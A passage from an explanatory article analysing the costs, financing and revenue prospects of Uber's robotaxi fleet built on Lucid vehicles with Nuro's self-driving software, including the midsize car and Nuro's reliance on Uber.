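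These figures cover only the vehicle and the loan. The owner also has to pay for electricity, insurance, cleaning, repairs and remote staff, and someone has to pay Nuro. Repairs could be a large expense because the busy car would reach the 100,000-mile limit of Lucid's standard battery warranty in about 16 months, though the redacted terms for robotaxis may differ.

Uber customers pay an average of about $14.60 per trip, or $2.92 a mile for a five-mile trip, based on figures from secwatch.observer. This is only a rough guide to fares because the average is worldwide and includes deliveries, where customers also pay for the food. At $14.60 a trip, the vehicle's cost would be almost half the fare at ten trips a day and about a fifth at thirty. Ten trips would leave little for other expenses, while thirty could leave a profit.

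Khosrowshahi's figure of roughly 25 to 30 trips a day for robotaxis on Uber's app supports the busy case, but it comes from small fleets in cities their operators chose carefully. The first hundred cars in a city can take the easiest trips, and the next thousand may wait longer for riders.

Uber's best argument is that it can combine robotaxis with human drivers. Suppose a city needs 400 cars on a quiet morning and 1,000 at six in the evening. A company with only robotaxis would have to buy 1,000 and leave 600 idle for much of the day, or make riders wait. Uber could run 400 robotaxis and rely on drivers for the rest. This is an advantage as long as enough drivers stay after robotaxis take the steady daytime work.

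The Gravity's battery should also help keep it in use. The thirty-trip example requires 225 miles a day, half the ordinary model's official range of 450 miles. Kothari notes that the car can add 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes at a fast enough charger. Lucid hasn't published the robotaxi's range, but it will be somewhat lower because the extra equipment uses power.

### What the midsize car would change

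Lucid plans to sell its midsize car for under $50,000. In the example, that price lowers the vehicle cost per paid mile by about a third. The saving is 18 cents a mile at thirty trips a day and 46 cents at ten, so the cheaper car helps most where demand is weak. Uber could put it in suburbs and smaller cities where a Gravity would sit idle too often to pay.

The midsize car's lower price would also reduce the capital that Uber or its operators have to raise. At $50,000 each, the 25,000 midsize cars Uber has agreed to buy would cost $1.25 billion before self-driving equipment. The same number of Gravitys would cost just over $2 billion.

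The saving isn't certain, since $50,000 is the price for private buyers and the car would need changes to work as a robotaxi. Kothari reports that Lucid hasn't said whether the robotaxi will be a version of the Cosmos (one of its planned midsize models) or something else. The schedule has probably slipped too. In February 2026 Lucid expected to start making midsize cars late that year, but by November it planned to launch them in the second half of 2027. The robotaxi version isn't due until late 2028, so Uber will have to build its first fleets with the expensive car.

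### Who will finance the fleet

Uber and its fleet operators can divide the purchases between them however they like. The readable parts of the contract name no operator and leave the form of the sales agreement for the companies to settle in good faith. Khosrowshahi expects Uber to pay for early fleets itself and investors to own later ones, so Uber will probably finance many of the first Gravitys.

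Rental companies are natural candidates to operate fleets because they already buy, clean and resell cars in large numbers. Hertz sold off 30,000 ordinary electric cars and is now moving into self-driving ones, according to Carscoops' *The Rental Giant That Dumped 30,000 EVs Is Now Betting On Self-Driving* (2026), though it isn't clear whether it will buy any Gravitys. The earlier sell-off suggests that owning electric cars in bulk is risky.

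Uber could promise an outside investor a minimum payment per car, even if the cars sit idle. This would make the investment safer and the loan cheaper, but Uber would still bear much of the risk of weak demand even though someone else owned the cars. Without such a promise, the investor would bear that risk and charge for it. In the ten-trip example, raising the interest rate from 8% to 12% adds about 12 cents per paid mile.

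The investor would also worry about resale. A Gravity robotaxi still has a steering wheel, so someone might buy it as an ordinary car, but it wouldn't be worth much after four years of heavy taxi work.

### Nuro: a first passenger fleet and one large customer

Nuro now has the carmaker and the ride service it lacked in 2024. If the service works, Nuro can show other carmakers a fleet that carries the public every day. It will also collect recordings of problems it rarely faced while delivering groceries, such as passengers who leave a door open.

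How Nuro earns money from the deal is mostly unknown. Uber licenses the Nuro Driver, so Uber or its fleet operators presumably pay the software fee, which the companies haven't published. The legible text of Uber's contract with Lucid includes no payment to Nuro. Lucid buys the sensors and computers from suppliers, so Nuro may earn little from the hardware unless it sells some of those parts.

The form of the fee would matter as much as its size. Suppose Nuro charged 20 cents per paid mile. With all 20,000 cars in service, it would receive $198 million a year if each car made thirty trips a day, but only $66 million at ten. A flat fee of $5,000 per car would bring in $100 million either way, and Uber or the operators would bear the risk of idle cars. These fees are hypothetical, but at 20 cents a mile, a hundred cars making thirty trips a day would earn Nuro less than $1 million a year. Nuro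 will therefore depend on its investors until Lucid delivers thousands of cars.

Uber is one of those investors. Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (2026) put Uber's investment in Nuro at $500 million in June 2026. The money helps Nuro survive until the fleet is large enough to matter, but it also makes Nuro dependent on Uber for both funding and revenue. If Uber slowed its purchases, Nuro could lose revenue and find it harder to raise money from others, because they would wonder what Uber had learned.

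Nuro could reduce that dependence by licensing its system to other companies, which was the purpose of its 2024 change of strategy. The readable parts of the Uber–Lucid contract don't prevent this, though Nuro's agreement with Uber might. Uber also has reasons to keep Nuro. Replacing it would require new software, tests and permits for a car designed around Nuro's specifications, and Uber would lose part of the value of its investment.

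Those reasons weaken when a customer starts with a new car. Lambert reported in October 2026 that Bolt had picked Nvidia's Alpamayo software to drive its midsize Lucids, even though Nuro had spent more than a year fitting its own system to the Gravity.
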